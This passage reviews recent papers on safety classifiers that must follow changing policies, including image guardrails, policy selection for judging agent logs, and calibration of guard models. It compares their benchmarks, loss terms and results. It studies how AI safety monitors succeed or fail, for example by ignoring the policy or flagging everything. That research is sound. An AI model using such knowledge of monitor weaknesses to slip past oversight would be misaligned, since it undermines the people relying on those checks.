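*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) introduces SafeEditBench, which applies five policies to the same images. The most permissive, L1, allows every image in the test. The strictest, L5, forbids even a kiss, and 59% of the images are unsafe under it. About half the images are edited copies in which, for example, a camera replaces a weapon, so a classifier also has to notice small differences.

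Piao and colleagues trained a model on one policy at a time. After ordinary training on L1, the model called every image safe under all five policies. Its accuracy on L1 was 100%, and its F1 score on each of the other four was 0. This is an extreme form of sticking, but L1 makes sticking unusually easy. Every correct answer under L1 is "safe", so the model can learn to answer correctly without using the image or the policy.

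Training on L5 did much less damage. The model's accuracy on L1 fell from 47.5% to 40.7% and its F1 score on L2 fell from 20.6 to 19.2, while its scores on L3 and L4 rose slightly. Piao and colleagues describe the losses as severe, but their figures support this only for training on L1.

They recommend reinforcement learning, which barely lowered scores on the other policies after training on L1. But it raised accuracy on L1 only to 50%, so it may have preserved the model's abilities mainly by changing the model very little. Their best model averaged 49.4 across the five policies, compared with 48.7 for the untrained model.

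Average scores can hide a failure to follow the policy. Flagging every image would earn an F1 score of 74 on L5, more than the untrained model's 70. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces PolicyShiftBench, a test that pairs the same image with two policies, one that allows it and one that forbids it. For instance, a policy for medical education may permit nudity that a family policy blocks. The model gets credit only if it judges the image correctly under both policies.

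A model that ignores the policy gives the same answer twice and scores 0. Random yes-or-no guessing gets both answers right a quarter of the time. The table shows results for 12 held-out policies.

| Model | F1 | Correct under both policies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained | 12.1 | 0.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 54.7 | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0 | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 48.4% |
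| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2 | 55.9% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 47.8 | 50.5% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 67.0 | 70.4% |

GuardReasoner had a moderate F1 score but almost never got both answers right, so it probably gave the same answer under both policies most of the time. PolicyShiftGuard-7B, which Song and colleagues made from the untrained model in the first row, did best on pairs. Its overall accuracy still fell from 86.3% on familiar policies to 69.9% on new ones, where people reached 90%.

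To train the model, Song and colleagues first shuffled the order and labels of the policies in each prompt, so that it couldn't rely on their position. They then trained it on pairs with a loss that includes

max(0, m − [s(forbidding policy) − s(permitting policy)]),

where s is the model's score for "unsafe" on the same image and m is the gap they want between the two scores. Suppose m is 1 and the scores are 2.0 and 1.8. The loss is then 0.8, and raising or lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change it. Only a larger difference between the policies reduces it.

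Without this term, training on the same pairs gave the 7B model an average F1 score of 59.2 across familiar and new policies, compared with 76.9 with the term and 72.9 before any training on pairs. The complete second stage raised the share of new pairs the 7B model judged correctly from 57.5% to 70.4%, but lowered the smaller model's share from 52.2% to 50.5%. The method may therefore need a model that is already good enough at reading policies.

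### Choosing which rule applies

These tests give the classifier the right policy. In practice, a company may have many policies, and a classifier that applies the wrong one can reach the wrong verdict even if it interprets that policy correctly. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to choose which policies to consult. The classifier receives a record of an agent's actions and short descriptions of the available policies, requests the full text of up to five, and then judges whether the agent behaved safely.

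Training rewards a valid format, a correct verdict and a selection that includes the right policy. Jiang and colleagues shuffle the policies and add decoys to discourage shortcuts. During reinforcement learning, the share of selections that included the right policy rose from 94.4% to 98.5%. But the average number of policies requested also rose, from about 1.9 to 3.2, and the reward did not penalize extra requests. Some of the improvement may therefore come from requesting more policies, although the model chose decoys less than 1% of the time.

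RePolicy's average F1 score on six tests of agent safety was 88.2, compared with 84.2 for the best of 19 other systems. A version trained without the policy selection step scored 85.8, so that step seems to have helped. The average calls for some caution because one of the six tests contained only unsafe runs, so a classifier that flagged everything would score 100 on it. On another test, RePolicy scored 62.8, lower than the 79 that flagging everything would have scored.

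Increasing the number of available policies from 10 to 50 reduced the rate of correct selection from 99.4% to 97.1%. The method also assumes that an applicable policy exists, and Jiang and colleagues leave open what a classifier should do when none applies or several conflict. They wrote the policies to cover their training data, so the results mainly concern choosing among rules and provide little evidence about new kinds of rules.

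### Why scores improve under a new rule

Training a classifier on one rule can improve its performance on a new rule because it learns features useful for both, such as the signs of a stolen password. It may also become better at interpreting rules, or its calibration may improve so that its scores fall on the right side of the threshold.

F1 scores can't separate better calibration from the other two. Suppose a classifier scores every violation at 0.4 and every acceptable case at 0.1, with a threshold of 0.5. It flags nothing, so its F1 score is 0. Adding 0.2 to every score raises its F1 score to 1, although it has learned nothing new about the cases. Its AUC is 1 before and after, so a general shift like this can't explain the transfer that Martin and Roger measured.

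Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct comparison in *UNIGUARD*. They presented each of 1,000 safety cases in several forms, such as a request, a conversation and an agent's log. One term in the training loss aligns the model's internal representations of a case across these forms, and another adjusts the model's confidence. To measure calibration error, they grouped predictions by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A classifier that is always 90% confident but right only 60% of the time has a calibration error of 30 points.

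Of the three tests, PolicyGuardBench supplies a written policy with each agent log, DynaBench supplies one with each conversation, and ATBench uses agent logs without written policies. Each table cell gives the F1 score, then the calibration error.

| Version | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 9.8 / 49.2 | 4.3 / 41.4 | 56.7 / 39.5 |
| UniGuard | 66.4 / 7.9 | 64.8 / 10.0 | 74.9 / 5.9 |
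| Without alignment | 42.6 / 10.6 | 37.6 / 8.9 | 64.4 / 5.7 |
| Without calibration term | 66.0 / 26.4 | 66.8 / 38.1 | 74.8 / 25.4 |

Removing the alignment term lowered F1 by 11 to 27 points but hardly affected calibration, while removing the calibration term worsened calibration but hardly affected F1. Shared features therefore seem to explain much of the improvement in verdicts, but perhaps not all of it. The original guard's score of 4.3 on PolicyGuardBench suggests that it flagged almost nothing, so ordinary training may account for some of the improvement simply by making it flag more.

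Better calibration is useful even when verdicts don't change. Pham and colleagues set a confidence threshold so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of familiar cases itself and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model. On the three new tests, UniGuard still decided 73% to 78% of cases, while the version without the calibration term decided 34% to 42%.

UniGuard's main training data contained no task-specific policies. When Pham and colleagues added policies from PolicyGuardBench's training set, the model's F1 score on that benchmark rose from 64.78 to 70.26. Its score rose only from 74.93 to 75.32 on DynaBench, which has other kinds of policies, and from 66.40 to 66.54 on ATBench. The model had apparently learned more about one family of policies without becoming much better at reading policies in general.

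Martin and Roger's results also suggest that a shared sense of what is harmful carried over between tasks. They asked their classifiers to summarise agent transcripts. Training directly on agent transcripts made a model more likely to mention the dangerous action and to describe it as suspicious. After training on cyber harm, a model mentioned the action no more often than before, but more often described it as suspicious. A model that had learned to flag anything harmful would behave this way, and would also do well on the main test, whose rule covers a broad range of misconduct. Some of the 75% may therefore come from overflowing that happened to help. They showed that instruction training preserves most of the performance on the original task, but this doesn't establish how much of the transfer to other tasks would survive.

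The paired images give the clearest evidence that PolicyShiftGuard-7B became better at reading rules. What the model recognises in an image and any general tendency to flag too much or too little are the same under both policies. It could therefore improve on new pairs only by responding differently to the policies' text. Those policies were mainly in English and had a similar format, so the result may not extend to other languages, legal documents or long policies that users write themselves.
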